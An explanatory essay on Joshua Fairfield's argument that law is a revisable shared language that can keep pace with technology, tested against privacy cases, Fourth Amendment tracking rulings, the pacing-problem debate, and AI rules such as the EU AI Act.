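# Joshua Fairfield's "Runaway Technology": law as a shared language that can keep up with technology

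## What does Fairfield mean by calling law a language?

Joshua Fairfield is a law professor at Washington and Lee University in Virginia who studies how law deals with new technology. He previously directed research and development at Rosetta Stone, which makes language-learning software, according to *Can Law Keep Up?*, a university profile of him. Fairfield (2021) combines these two interests in *Runaway Technology*. He argues that law can keep pace with technical change because law is itself a kind of technology, which people build out of language and can rebuild when they need to.

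Fairfield wrote the book against what he calls technological fatalism, the common opinion that technology moves too fast for law to guide it. The opening chapter gives everyday examples that seem to support this opinion, though Fairfield does not think they support any general rule. Money went from dollars to checks to credit cards to Bitcoin faster than regulators could react. When Apple put end-to-end encryption on its phones, James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned that police would be unable to stop crimes. Fairfield holds that the trouble is mostly American, that many other countries do regulate these technologies, and that technology companies spread the fatalist story, which he calls "propaganda," to escape responsibility for the damage they do. But a story that benefits the people who spread it can still be true, so Fairfield also needs an account of law that implies fatalism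 is false.

### The argument in five steps

Fairfield writes as if talking across a table and describes a book as half of a conversation. Set in order, the argument of the opening chapter goes like this:

1. Humans cooperate in very large numbers, and they manage it through language.
2. Law is a special part of language, the part in which people state how they have decided to live together.
3. When circumstances change, people revise the language they use to cooperate.
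4. New technology is now the biggest change in people's circumstances.
5. People can therefore revise law to meet new technology.

The first and third steps draw on evolutionary history. Ants and bees also cooperate in huge numbers, but their ways of cooperating can change only as fast as their genes. Fairfield says humans took over the planet because they began to upgrade their cultural and linguistic "software" instead of waiting for genetic upgrades. As nomads became farmers, farmers became town dwellers, and town dwellers organized themselves into nations, people worked out rules for each new way of living.

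This history shows only that people can change their rules within a lifetime, which no ant colony can do. Engineers also work at the speed of culture and get things done by talking to each other, so the comparison with insects doesn't show whether lawmakers can move faster than Apple.

Fairfield also uses "law" in a different sense from the fatalists who complain that it is out of date. They mean the rules now in force, while he mostly means the activity of revising them. He compares people who look only at present rules to drivers who watch the speedometer when they need to know how fast the car is accelerating. This is a fair point about where to look, but it also means that the disagreement is partly verbal, since the rules could be years behind while the method for changing them works well. Fairfield concludes that people can make law keep up with technology. He does not promise that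 they will, and he warns that the gap between society and its tools will widen unless they start now.

### Social technology and cooperative fictions

Fairfield calls the norms, rules and institutions that people invent to live together "social technology." On Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, he explained the idea using the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's definition of technology as "the domain of problems and their solutions." By that definition, a statute is as much a technology as a pump is. Fairfield said that law addresses the problem of how to live together without violence.

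People often have a choice between a social solution and a physical one. A teacher can speak to a classroom or record a podcast. Gus Hurwitz, the program's host, offered the example of floods, which Fairfield accepted. A town can keep people from building near the river, write a building code, or put up levees. The two kinds of solution also depend on each other. Fairfield's example is contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. He said the apps in Virginia and California protected privacy well, but people distrusted them and did not use them. New Zealand's were much more intrusive, he said, but they worked because people trusted the government to do what it had promised with the data. Fairfield gave no figures, and the places differed in other ways. Still, the example shows what he means by a failure of social technology, since people did not use apps that were technically good.

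Fairfield argues that if law is technology, it is nonsense to say that law always lags technology, because that would mean technology lags technology. But one technology can lag another, as batteries lag the phones they power. His next point is more useful: what develops fastest is what people put their effort into. On that view, law is slow because people neglect it, and a society could decide to put more effort into it.

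Ryan Calo, a law professor who also writes on technology, respectfully mentions Fairfield's broad use of the word "technology" in Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, but doesn't adopt it. Calo reserves the word for objects and systems that people craft to extend what humans can do, though he claims no special authority for that choice. Fairfield's argument doesn't depend much on the label, since he could drop it and still claim that people designed their institutions and can redesign them.

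In Fairfield's account, people design "cooperative fictions," things that exist because people jointly treat them as real. His list includes statutes, kingdoms, money, contracts, the State of California and the days of the week, and he cites Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind, for the idea. Calling these things fictions does not mean they are false; a dollar can still buy lunch. Nothing in nature marks off next Tuesday, but if a dozen people all treat it as a real day, they can turn up in the same room at the same time. Law helps far larger groups coordinate in the same way. Fairfield thinks it starts when people who deal with each other settle on rules about their relationships and their resources. Those rules run into other people's rules, and some spread from a relationship to a community and then to a whole jurisdiction.

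### Where legal words get their meaning

If revising law means revising language, it matters how words get their meaning. Many statutes open with a list of definitions, but Fairfield, drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, thinks that the important legal words do not get their meaning from what drafters write down. On his view, writing new definitions is not enough to change what those words mean.

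The young Wittgenstein held that a meaningful sentence is a picture of a possible state of affairs, built from names that stand for simple things. He later abandoned this view, and wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that, for a large class of cases though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language." One of his examples is a builder who calls out "Slab!" to a helper. If the helper responds correctly, he has understood the word, and there is no further fact about its meaning for him to grasp. Wittgenstein called such talk, together with the activity it belongs to, a "language-game." The Point's *On Language Games* gives the example of "hit," which means one thing on a baseball field and another in a war, with no higher standard to settle which is correct. Fairfield similarly says that language comes from use by a community in a context.

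Fairfield develops this idea most fully in his writing on the word "privacy." He used Wittgenstein's term in the title of a 2018 book review, *The Language-Game of Privacy*, and in 2022 he published a long article in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* called "You Keep Using That Word." Legal scholars have complained for decades that nobody can say what privacy is. Fairfield replies in the article that the mistake is trying to define it. He argues that people use the word in many ways and a definition keeps only some of them, so every gain in precision loses part of what people meant. He compares lawyers to Procrustes, who in Greek legend stretched his guests or cut off their feet to make them fit his bed.

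Fairfield would have lawyers reason by analogy rather than from a definition of privacy. They would ask whether a new case resembles, in the respects that matter, the cases in which people already speak of privacy. One definition he cites, from the legal scholar Charles Fried, is that privacy is control over knowledge about oneself. This covers a stolen medical file, but not a neighbor who stands outside the bathroom window every morning and learns nothing new after the first week. As most people use the word, the neighbor is still invading somebody's privacy on the eighth day. Lawyers can patch the definition, but then somebody will find another case it misses.

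Fairfield believes the demand for a definition does practical harm because companies exploit it. On Tech Refactored, he gave the example of "Do Not Track," a proposed setting that would let people tell websites not to follow them around the internet. He said companies publicly committed to it, then wrecked the process by insisting that nobody could tell them what "do not track" meant. People have no agreed definition of liberty or security either, but they don't conclude that they can't have any. When pressed to define privacy, Fairfield offered "the set of contexts in which humans make reasonable bids for privacy." He admitted at once that this is circular, but said language works that way, since people explain justice and fairness in terms of each other.

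Hurwitz objected that every website has to keep some record of its visitors, for billing or to fix faults, and that this looks like tracking. A company that faces serious penalties wants to know in advance what counts as tracking. Fairfield answered that all statutes have this problem, since every word in them has several meanings, and that courts exist to choose among the readings. That is true, but it does not help the company much until a court has chosen. His answer also makes the outcome depend heavily on how courts read the word "reasonable" in his account of privacy.

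Privacy scholars are still having the same dispute. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, María Angel and Ryan Calo argue that their field has suffered from giving up on defining its subject. They say that unless scholars can explain what the concept of privacy contributes, they cannot explain why discrimination or misinformation should count as a privacy problem. They mainly criticize Daniel Solove, whose work Fairfield cites throughout his article. Solove (2026) defends the view that privacy is many different things linked by family resemblance, with no single feature common to all of them. Angel and Calo's criticism also applies to Fairfield, because someone reasoning by analogy can always find another resemblance, and Fairfield gives no rule for when to stop.

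The theory has a second, internal difficulty. Fairfield objects to companies that publish a "privacy policy" saying they will collect and sell customers' data. He says they are misusing the word and that "data use policy" would be the honest name. But if use makes meaning, and every company on the internet uses the phrase this way, it is hard to see why they are wrong. Fairfield answers that a language has something like an immune system, in that speakers can tell each other when a word is being misused. This works as long as speakers accept correction from each other. Fairfield thinks Americans increasingly do not, because they have split into groups that use the same words differently, and he regards this split as the main thing wrong with American law. His argument therefore depends on a shared language that, by his own account, the United States is losing.

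### Revising "all men are created equal"

Fairfield's favorite example of how legal language gets revised is the line in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. The men who adopted it in 1776 lived in a country that held people in slavery, and the word "men" left out women. In *Chasing Runaway Technology with Joshua A. T. Fairfield*, an interview with the legal software company Filevine, he said that later speakers turned the line into something like "all people are equal under the rule of law." Some of them then went further, with language such as #MeToo, the hashtag women used to describe harassment at work. In the book, he writes the phrase as "all [people] are created equal" and explains in a note that the original wording of a basic norm must not become a trap for those who inherit it.

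The example shows how a revision can keep the force of the old sentence while changing whom it covers. People who objected to being excluded could quote a principle their opponents already honored, so they did not have to invent one.

#MeToo is a harder case. Fairfield (2021), in *Law and the Language of the Future*, a short essay for his publisher's blog, writes that inventing language which brings injustice to light "is the invention of law." Most lawyers would put it differently. They would say that the hashtag changed what people were prepared to put up with, and that it became law only where a legislature or a court acted on the change. Fairfield knows the difference, and in the same essay he describes community norms that officials later codify as statutes and judgments. But he gives the name "law" to the whole sequence, and other people use it for the last stage.

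### Why the task falls to lawyers

Fairfield considers religion and science as sources of the new fictions before he turns to lawyers. Religion once told people how to orient themselves in the world, but he thinks it has lost its hold on the young and the educated by making claims about physical fact that it cannot check. Science can establish facts and show how to do things, but not why or whether to do them. Scientists must still choose which experiments to run, and Fairfield thinks they mostly choose, without admitting it, by what will bring a corporation profit. He gives no figures for this in the opening chapter, and it fits drug trials better than astronomy. His objection to calling technology neutral does not depend on that claim. People built the atom bomb and Facebook for a purpose, and an engineer who says that technology is neutral leaves the purpose unstated. In the blog essay,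 Fairfield says law should supply technology with its "guiding why."

In Fairfield's view, lawyers have neglected this job. He says legal scholars began imitating economists and running surveys, and law became "a not particularly useful subbranch of economics." Fairfield himself trained in the economic analysis of law at the University of Chicago. He has no objection to mathematics or scientific tools, but he thinks scholars who see their job as measuring how people respond to rules will not try to write a sentence as good as "all people are created equal," and will only be second-rate economists. This criticism is sweeping. A study of whether a privacy rule has changed what companies do can also show whether the rule needs rewriting, and constantly revising the law would seem to require many such studies.

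### Authority and force

Even if law is made of language, it doesn't change the way ordinary language does. English speakers changed what "cool" means without taking a vote, but a statute stays as it is until a legislature amends it or a court reads it differently. The state also enforces the law, so a person who wrongly claims somebody else's car as "mine" may go to prison.

Fairfield's answer on authority, given in the blog essay, is that laws "emerge from community language". People who live together form norms, and officials write them down afterwards. On Tech Refactored, he described courts in a similar way. Two groups bring a judge two stories about what a rule means, and the judge, without inventing anything, "kills off one of those stories" and lets the other grow. This plausibly explains where many rules come from, but not why the written version binds people who never shared the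 norm, or why a norm that nearly everybody shares can go decades without being enacted. Fairfield himself complains that American law hardly restrains government surveillance even where citizens broadly agree that it should, so a community's language can change without changing the law.

The image of the judge who kills stories seems to come from Robert Cover, a Yale law professor whose 1983 article on law and narrative Fairfield cites in his work on privacy. Cover (1986) later published the classic statement of the objection from force, *Violence and the Word*. In it he disagreed with scholars who had put interpretation at the center of law, among them Ronald Dworkin and James Boyd White. White had described law as a kind of rhetoric, a set of resources for claiming and declaring what is significant. Cover did not deny this, but he insisted that legal talk takes place within an organized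 practice of violence, which White and Dworkin had mostly left out.

Cover's main example is the sentencing of a convicted defendant, who sits quietly through the hearing and then walks under escort to a cell. Cover argued that most prisoners in the United States walk because they know officers will drag or beat them there if they do not, however civil the hearing looks. He did not want anyone to pretend "that we talk our prisoners into jail." He was not against prisons, and said the balance of terror was very often just as he would want it. He thought property law also rests on force, though this seldom shows. When people care enough about an outcome to act on it, officials are usually willing to use force to stop them.

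Part of Cover's argument bears directly on Fairfield's claim that meaning comes from a community's shared use of words. The judge and the prisoner both use the word "punishment," and may even agree on what justifies it. But one is dominating the other, and Cover thought that experiences so different destroy whatever meaning the two had in common. If Cover is right, the people in a courtroom may not be the kind of community Fairfield's claim requires.

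Fairfield does not answer this in the opening chapter or in these interviews. When he speaks of force, he treats it as something that law restrains or that corrupts rule-making. He says that after the spear was invented, people needed rules to separate just killing from murder. He also says that good communities do not use coercion to decide which rules to adopt, because a person with a gun to their head is no longer discussing anything. Both remarks are about how people ought to make rules, while Cover was writing about what happens after the rules are made. Fairfield's own examples also tend to support Cover. He told Hurwitz that "a lot of people went to jail" to show that law had no trouble reaching cryptocurrency.

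Wittgenstein offers a better reply than any Fairfield gives. A judge's "five years" has its meaning because marshals and guards act on it, just as the builder's "Slab!" has its meaning because somebody acts on it. Cover comes close to this when he calls the judge's word "a mandate for the deeds of others." On this reading, force is part of the language-game, so law can be both a language and coercive. But we then have to give up the friendly picture of law as people working out together how to live, because some of them are there only because they cannot leave.

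The five steps mostly withstand Cover's objection. Their conclusion requires the content of law to be in words that people can change, and it is, whoever backs them. But the objection does affect who counts as the "people" who change the words. Enslaved Americans had no vote on the meaning of "all men," and it took a civil war before the country's law began to cover them. Cover lists the secession of the Confederate states among the disputes over constitutional meaning that carried the seeds of violence from the start.

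## How does law adapt to new technology, and is it fast enough?

Fairfield thinks law usually adapts through legal analogy, the same kind of reasoning he recommends for privacy. A judge who matches an unforeseen case to an older one can use the older case's rule, so the rule often exists before the technology does. This is less dramatic than the revision of "all men are created equal", which took a war and most of a century.

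### Old rules for new cases

Fairfield gave Filevine three examples of existing law applying to new technology. Somebody who kills a person by hacking a pacemaker has committed murder, just as if they had used a club. Bitcoin will pass to its owner's heirs because a court will treat it as property, which any practicing lawyer would see within a couple of minutes. An asteroid would belong to whoever gets hold of it first, and Fairfield expects any first-year law student to give that answer.

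The pacemaker is the easiest of these cases, since murder depends on the killing and the intent, and hardly on the weapon. The Bitcoin answer is also right, though an heir without the owner's private key inherits bitcoin that nobody can spend. The asteroid is harder than Fairfield suggests. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim one, and in 2015 the US Congress passed a statute that lets American companies own what they extract. The law was in place before anyone mined an asteroid, but much of it came from diplomats and legislators, and the old rule of first possession would not have been a complete answer.

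Fairfield thinks the common law, which judges build up case by case, adapts especially quickly because a judge can answer a question that no legislature has considered. In 1997, for instance, a federal court in Ohio held that a company sending unwanted e-mail had trespassed on the computers of CompuServe, an internet provider. Trespass of this kind had traditionally required somebody to touch the property.

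In civil-law countries, where enacted codes are the main source of law, judges do not formally set precedents. Fairfield says scholars there do similar work by collecting cases into a narrative in a treatise, which then greatly influences the courts. He noticed this while writing the book in Munich and Florence. He gave Filevine no example of a treatise that settled a question about new technology, so it is hard to tell whether law adapts more slowly this way than through precedent.

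### "Unfair or deceptive"

Fairfield's best example of adaptation starts from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which prohibited "unfair methods of competition." Congress considered listing the forbidden practices and decided not to. In 1938 it added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," which let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protect consumers as well as competitors. This wording is an open-ended standard, a general rule that officials and judges apply case by case.

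The FTC soon applied the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices to the internet. Americans began to shop and browse online in the mid-to-late 1990s, and in 1998 the FTC brought its first internet privacy case, accusing GeoCities, a company that hosted personal web pages, of misleading people about what it did with their information. The analogy was close, because a company that promises to use data in one way and then uses it in another deceives its customers much as a dishonest advertiser does. From 2005 the FTC also brought cases against companies whose security was too weak to keep hackers out, and it came to argue that weak security could be "unfair" whatever the company had promised.

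Wyndham, a hotel company, fought this second argument in court. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said they took card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel's system used "micros," the name of its developer, as both user name and password. Wyndham replied that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity, and that nobody had told the company what security the law required.

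The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) and let the case go forward. It held that Wyndham had a right to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to certainty about how the FTC would read it. The judges noted that the FTC had published a guidebook on data security and had already brought complaints against other companies. The court's reasoning is a better answer to Gus Hurwitz's objection about advance notice than Fairfield's own reply was, because officials make a vague word clearer as they apply it and companies can read what they have done.

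Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, describe how people tried to protect their privacy using other laws and failed. American Express cardholders sued the company for selling their names, relying on a rule against using another person's name for profit. They lost because the court thought the sale had not deprived any of them of the value of their name. Another group sued DoubleClick, an online advertising firm, under a wiretapping statute, and lost because the websites they visited had consented to the tracking. Airline passengers sued for breach of contract after airlines gave their records to the government following the September 11, 2001, attacks, but most could not show that the breach had caused them any loss.

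Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's cases now work like a body of common law, because company lawyers study each one to see what the agency will accept. But nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, and Geoffrey Manne, founder of the International Center for Law and Economics, doubts that separate data-security settlements amount to a common law. The settlements are also a problem for Fairfield's picture of a judge who eliminates one of two competing stories, because in most of these cases no judge chose between them. A company that settles may agree with the FTC's reading, or may just want to end the case.

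### The tiny constable

Fairfield's example of an analogy that failed comes from the law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to make one. In 2005 agents attached a GPS tracker under a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing drugs. Their warrant had run out the day before, and it did not cover Maryland, where they found the Jeep. They followed Jones's movements for 28 days, and he later received a life sentence. The government argued that it had not needed a warrant, because anyone can see a car on a public road.

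In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agents had conducted a search, but the justices disagreed about why. Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, reasoned that the agents had intruded on Jones's property to get information, which would have counted as a search when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. He thought a constable hiding in a coach to track its owner was a comparison "not far afield." Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, replied that this would have required "a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both," and objected to deciding the case by 18th-century tort law.

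Fairfield thinks the comparison leaves out what matters about tracking. A constable has some reason to watch a particular coach, and he forgets most of what he sees within a few weeks. A tracking system can record everybody, and police can search the records later for suspects. Fairfield would instead compare it to the panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

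Scalia's reasoning won the case for Jones, and Scalia said he did not need an 18th-century equivalent. The problem was cases in which police touch nothing. Alito pointed out that phone companies could track the more than 322 million wireless devices Americans had by June 2011.

That case had already begun in 2011, when police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. According to the UNC School of Government's summary of *Carpenter v. United States*, one of the men named 15 accomplices and gave officers some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then got Timothy Carpenter's location records from phone companies without a warrant, relying on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people cannot expect privacy in information they hand over to a bank or a phone company. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to these records.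 In a passage that Constitutional Law Reporter (2018) quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phone companies are unlike a "nosy neighbor" because "their memory is nearly infallible." Fairfield makes nearly the same objection to the constable.

With a geofence warrant, police start with a place and a time instead of a suspect, and ask a company which phones were there. The first federal use of these warrants was in 2016, according to The Markup (2020), citing The New York Times. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, according to IAPP's *Google publishes history of US geofence warrants* (2021). A 2019 warrant covered everyone within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery, and led police to Okello Chatrie.

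In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Elena Kagan's majority opinion argues almost entirely by analogy. The records in *Carpenter* placed a phone within an area of an eighth of a square mile or more, about a hundred times a day. Google's records placed one within about 20 meters, about every two minutes. Samuel Alito dissented and pointed to other features of the case, such as the short period, the public setting and Chatrie's choice to switch the service on. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but compared the record to a diary, and so counted it among the "papers" the Fourth Amendment protects. All three had the facts right but disagreed about which resemblances matter, which a judge has to decide before using an analogy to decide a case.

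The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the decision will probably not help Chatrie himself, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. The justices also left open whether this warrant was valid. By then, Google had moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, so police can no longer get them from Google. The ruling still matters for the many other apps that collect location data.

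The delays in these cases are easy to count:

| Practice | Under way by | Ruling against it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to phone calls without entering the property | 1928 | 1967 | 39 |
| Tracking Jones's Jeep by GPS | 2005 | 2012 | 7 |
| Weak data security at Wyndham | 2008 | 2015 | 7 |
| Using phone-company location records against Carpenter | 2011 | 2018 | 7 |
| Geofence warrants | 2016 | 2026 | 10 |

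Most of the delays would be longer if counted from when each technology became common, since most Americans had cell phones well before 2011. But the FTC's action against GeoCities came within a few years of the web becoming popular. One reason for the difference is that the FTC can start a case itself, while the Supreme Court has to wait for someone like Jones to appeal.

### Natural selection and Thomas Kuhn

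Fairfield doesn't think the tiny constable counts against his theory. He says the landscape is "littered with laws that don't work," but that these no more prove legal analogy has failed than extinct species prove evolution doesn't happen. He thinks people should watch the laws that survive.

He also compares law to science as Thomas Kuhn described it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that scientists share a model until it stops solving their problems, and then younger scientists take up a new one, rather than advancing by refuting one hypothesis after another. Fairfield says a good law survives new technologies the way a sound theory survives repeated experiments, and he gives Section 5 as his example.

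The test of surviving attempts at refutation comes from Karl Popper, whom Fairfield says Kuhn was correcting. Kuhn's own account fits the wiretapping cases better. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a phone line from the street was not a search, because nobody had entered a house. For decades the Court continued to treat a search as a physical intrusion, while dissenting justices objected that this missed the point. Then in 1967 it adopted a new test, under which the government conducts a search when it violates a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy."

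The point about extinction is sound, since one bad analogy does not show that law cannot adapt. But the same reply would excuse any number of bad analogies. No record of cases could count against the theory if successes are treated as adaptation and failures as selection. Legal ideas can also return after they seem extinct. Scalia relied on trespass in *Jones* 45 years after the Court had seemed to abandon it, though he maintained that the Court had never done so.

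A more serious problem is that a law can survive because it suits powerful people. Solove and Hartzog report that internet companies in the 1990s wanted to regulate themselves, and that they posted privacy policies partly to keep Congress from passing stricter laws. This largely worked. Only 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but nearly all the most popular commercial ones had one by 2001. The FTC could then hold companies to promises they had written themselves. Section 5 passed Fairfield's test partly because the industry had helped block competing laws.

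The comparison also doesn't establish how quickly law must adapt, because species have no deadline for adapting. Fairfield himself repeats the old joke that science progresses "one funeral at a time," which would be too slow for rules about phones.

### The propaganda claim

Fairfield argues that the claim "law can't keep up" is industry propaganda, and his evidence comes mostly from abroad. In his blog essay, he says that Australia and New Zealand acted promptly against the spread of violence on social media, and that Germany restrained Nazi propaganda on Facebook after Facebook claimed this was impossible. The European Union passed rules on personal data, tested them and rewrote them, and American states are now copying them. He adds that American platforms discovered, very late, that they could act against disinformation after all.

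These examples are good evidence that the technology did not cause the American delay, since other countries faced much the same products. Germany is the strongest example because a company had said that compliance was impossible. They are weaker evidence that law adapts in time. Australia passed its statute in April 2019, about three weeks after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That is very fast for a legislature, but the killings had already happened. Europe legislated early, with a data-protection directive in 1995, nine years before Facebook existed, but Facebook still built a huge business there.

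Fairfield infers the companies' motive mainly from the fact that they benefit. The history of privacy policies partly supports him, but in the 1990s the industry wanted law to stay out, which is different from saying that law is too slow. People with nothing to sell also think law is slow, and in the location cases the government benefited from old rules and argued for keeping them. Fairfield also gives an innocent explanation for some of the delay in the book's opening chapter, where he writes that lawyers and judges often wait years for a technology to mature because they think it would be a mistake to make law too early.

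### The pacing problem

The best-known academic version of the complaint is the "pacing problem," a phrase that Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped to popularize in a book he co-edited in 2011. Marchant argued that the gap between technology and law grows because legislators write rules for existing technology, so the rules go out of date, and because legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower.

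Fairfield and Marchant disagree less than they seem to, because there are three separate questions: whether law can adapt to a new technology, whether it does, and whether it does so before the harm is done. Fairfield has a strong case that law can adapt. Marchant doesn't need to deny this, since a legislature that can pass a statute may still not do so.

Whether law changes depends a good deal on who has to change it. The FTC and the courts found ways to apply old words to new technology. Congress did much less, and Justice Alito complained about this in *Jones*, writing that when technology changes dramatically, "the best solution to privacy concerns may be legislative," because legislators can draw detailed lines and judge what the public wants. Congress had done so for wiretapping soon after the 1967 ruling. But Congress and most states had passed nothing on GPS tracking by police, so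 the justices had to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

Marchant has the stronger argument on timing. Old law works in time when it already covers the new case, as it did with the pacemaker. When judges have to find a new analogy, somebody usually has to be hurt first and then sue or appeal. Wyndham's customers lost their data seven years before the appeals court ruled. Police sent Google more than eleven thousand geofence warrants in one year before the Supreme Court decided that using one was a search.

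Delay can also change how a court rules. Alito warned in *Jones* that technology alters what people expect, and that people who dislike a new intrusion may come to accept it as inevitable. A court that asks what privacy people reasonably expect could then find that they no longer expect any. This should worry Fairfield more than most, because he thinks words get their meaning from use, and people who have lived with tracking for long enough may start to use "privacy" to mean something narrower. But as of 2026, after ten years of geofence warrants, five justices still thought that people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location, though three did not think Chatrie could.

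## What does the argument imply for rules on AI?

Fairfield thinks existing law covers much of what people do with AI. In Washington and Lee's *Faculty Spotlight*, he asks what would happen if he murdered somebody with a lightsaber, and answers, "It's still murder." Like the pacemaker example, this case is easy because somebody meant to kill. Many disputes about AI are hard because nobody intended the result.

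He also calls AI "the grown-up version" of the privacy problem, because he sees the two as ends of one pipeline, in which companies gather data about people and use it to train systems that do work people used to do. If he is right, a rule about collecting data is also a rule about AI, and the FTC has used one that way. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, of deceiving users about face recognition. The company settled and agreed to delete the algorithms it had built from users' photos. But developers also train models on public text and on exercises that a computer grades, and privacy rules affect this training much less.

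Fairfield's wider argument has implications for AI that he does not draw in the book's opening chapter. If words get their meaning from use, and drafters cannot foresee every use, legislators should write open-ended standards and let officials and judges apply them. If law begins when people find language for an injury, people should name new injuries early. And if law belongs to the people who live under it, AI companies should not decide for everyone else what "safe" means. They largely do so now, because the leading companies publish their own frameworks for which risks they will accept, as websites in the 1990s wrote their own privacy policies.

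Naming injuries early can conflict with keeping standards general. For example, a statute against "deepfakes" (AI-made images or recordings of real people) might cover a fake nude photograph made with AI but not the same picture made by hand.

### Dickinson's case for leaving AI to the courts

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) starts from nearly the same premise as Fairfield but gives the opposite advice. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, agrees that general law adapts to new technology, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to judges. He says people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws they don't need.

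His first case is the printing press. The Catholic Church at first praised it as a "divine art," but once Protestants began using it, the Church demanded papal approval for new publications and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown licensed printers and censored books before publication. Dickinson then turns to the 1950s, when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, and publishers who feared regulation adopted a code that restricted American comics for decades.

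Elevators are Fairfield's best example, because courts and legislatures both responded to them. Courts mostly applied the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others, while legislatures wrote detailed statutes. In many states nobody under 18 could operate an elevator that went faster than 200 feet per minute, and New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. Some women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

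These cases don't prove as much as Dickinson wants. The Church and the Crown were protecting their own power, which is different from a public deciding how to live with a machine. Congress never passed a comic-book law. Some elevator statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, and Dickinson concedes in a note that unwise safety standards are not his main worry. He gives no accident figures to show that judges alone would have kept riders as safe.

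Dickinson is more convincing on chatbots that make false accusations. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, points out that defamation law requires somebody to publish a false and damaging statement through some fault, but has never required a human author. A company could therefore be liable if it designed its chatbot badly, or if it knew about the falsehood and kept publishing it. One of his precedents is a Georgia case about a phone book that misprinted an auto shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear."

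Self-driving cars are harder, since it may be impossible to say why a neural network mistook stopped cars for scenery. Dickinson says judges could leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance, or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which courts presume carelessness if that kind of accident seldom happens without it. An English court applied it in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell on a pedestrian. All of these options are old, as Dickinson says. But the choice among them determines who pays for a new industry's accidents, and it isn't obvious why judges should make it instead of legislators.

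Dickinson's main reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed for a good rule is scattered among millions of people, who often can't put it into words, so no legislature can collect it. Dickinson also expects large companies to shape any statute meant to restrain them, and statutes to outlive the technology they describe. His examples include a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state.

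Fairfield could accept most of what Dickinson says about murder, fraud and defamation, but they disagree about why general law is valuable. Dickinson values it because it stays the same while technology changes, so that people can plan, and he wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general." Fairfield values it because people can keep revising what it means, and he wants more of them to take part. Dickinson thinks bad law mostly comes from panic, while Fairfield blames neglect and the companies that encourage it. Both distrust those companies. Dickinson fears they will capture new statutes, and the Mississippi law is evidence for this. Fairfield fears they will write the rules themselves if nobody else does, a concern supported by the privacy policies of the 1990s.

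Fairfield's approach does better with intimate deepfakes. Defamation law can deal with a fake nude image that somebody passes off as real. It is harder to apply to an image labeled as fake, which may contain no false statement but still humiliates the person in it. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. A court could have stretched an old rule to compensate some victims, but it could not have created a new federal crime or a 48-hour deadline.

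### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether open-ended standards work for AI, though Fairfield does not propose this test himself. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by how people would use it. It banned some uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. ChatGPT came out the following year. A model that can write poems and screen job applicants has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme well. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The Act regulates these models by what they can do.

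| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| June 2026 | Parliament votes to postpone the high-risk duties |
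| August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure duties begin to apply |
| December 2027 | Most high-risk duties apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The early part of this record supports both sides of the argument about pace. The proposal was out of date before it became law, as Marchant would have predicted. But legislators found new language for a new kind of product about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is the kind of revision Fairfield says people can make.

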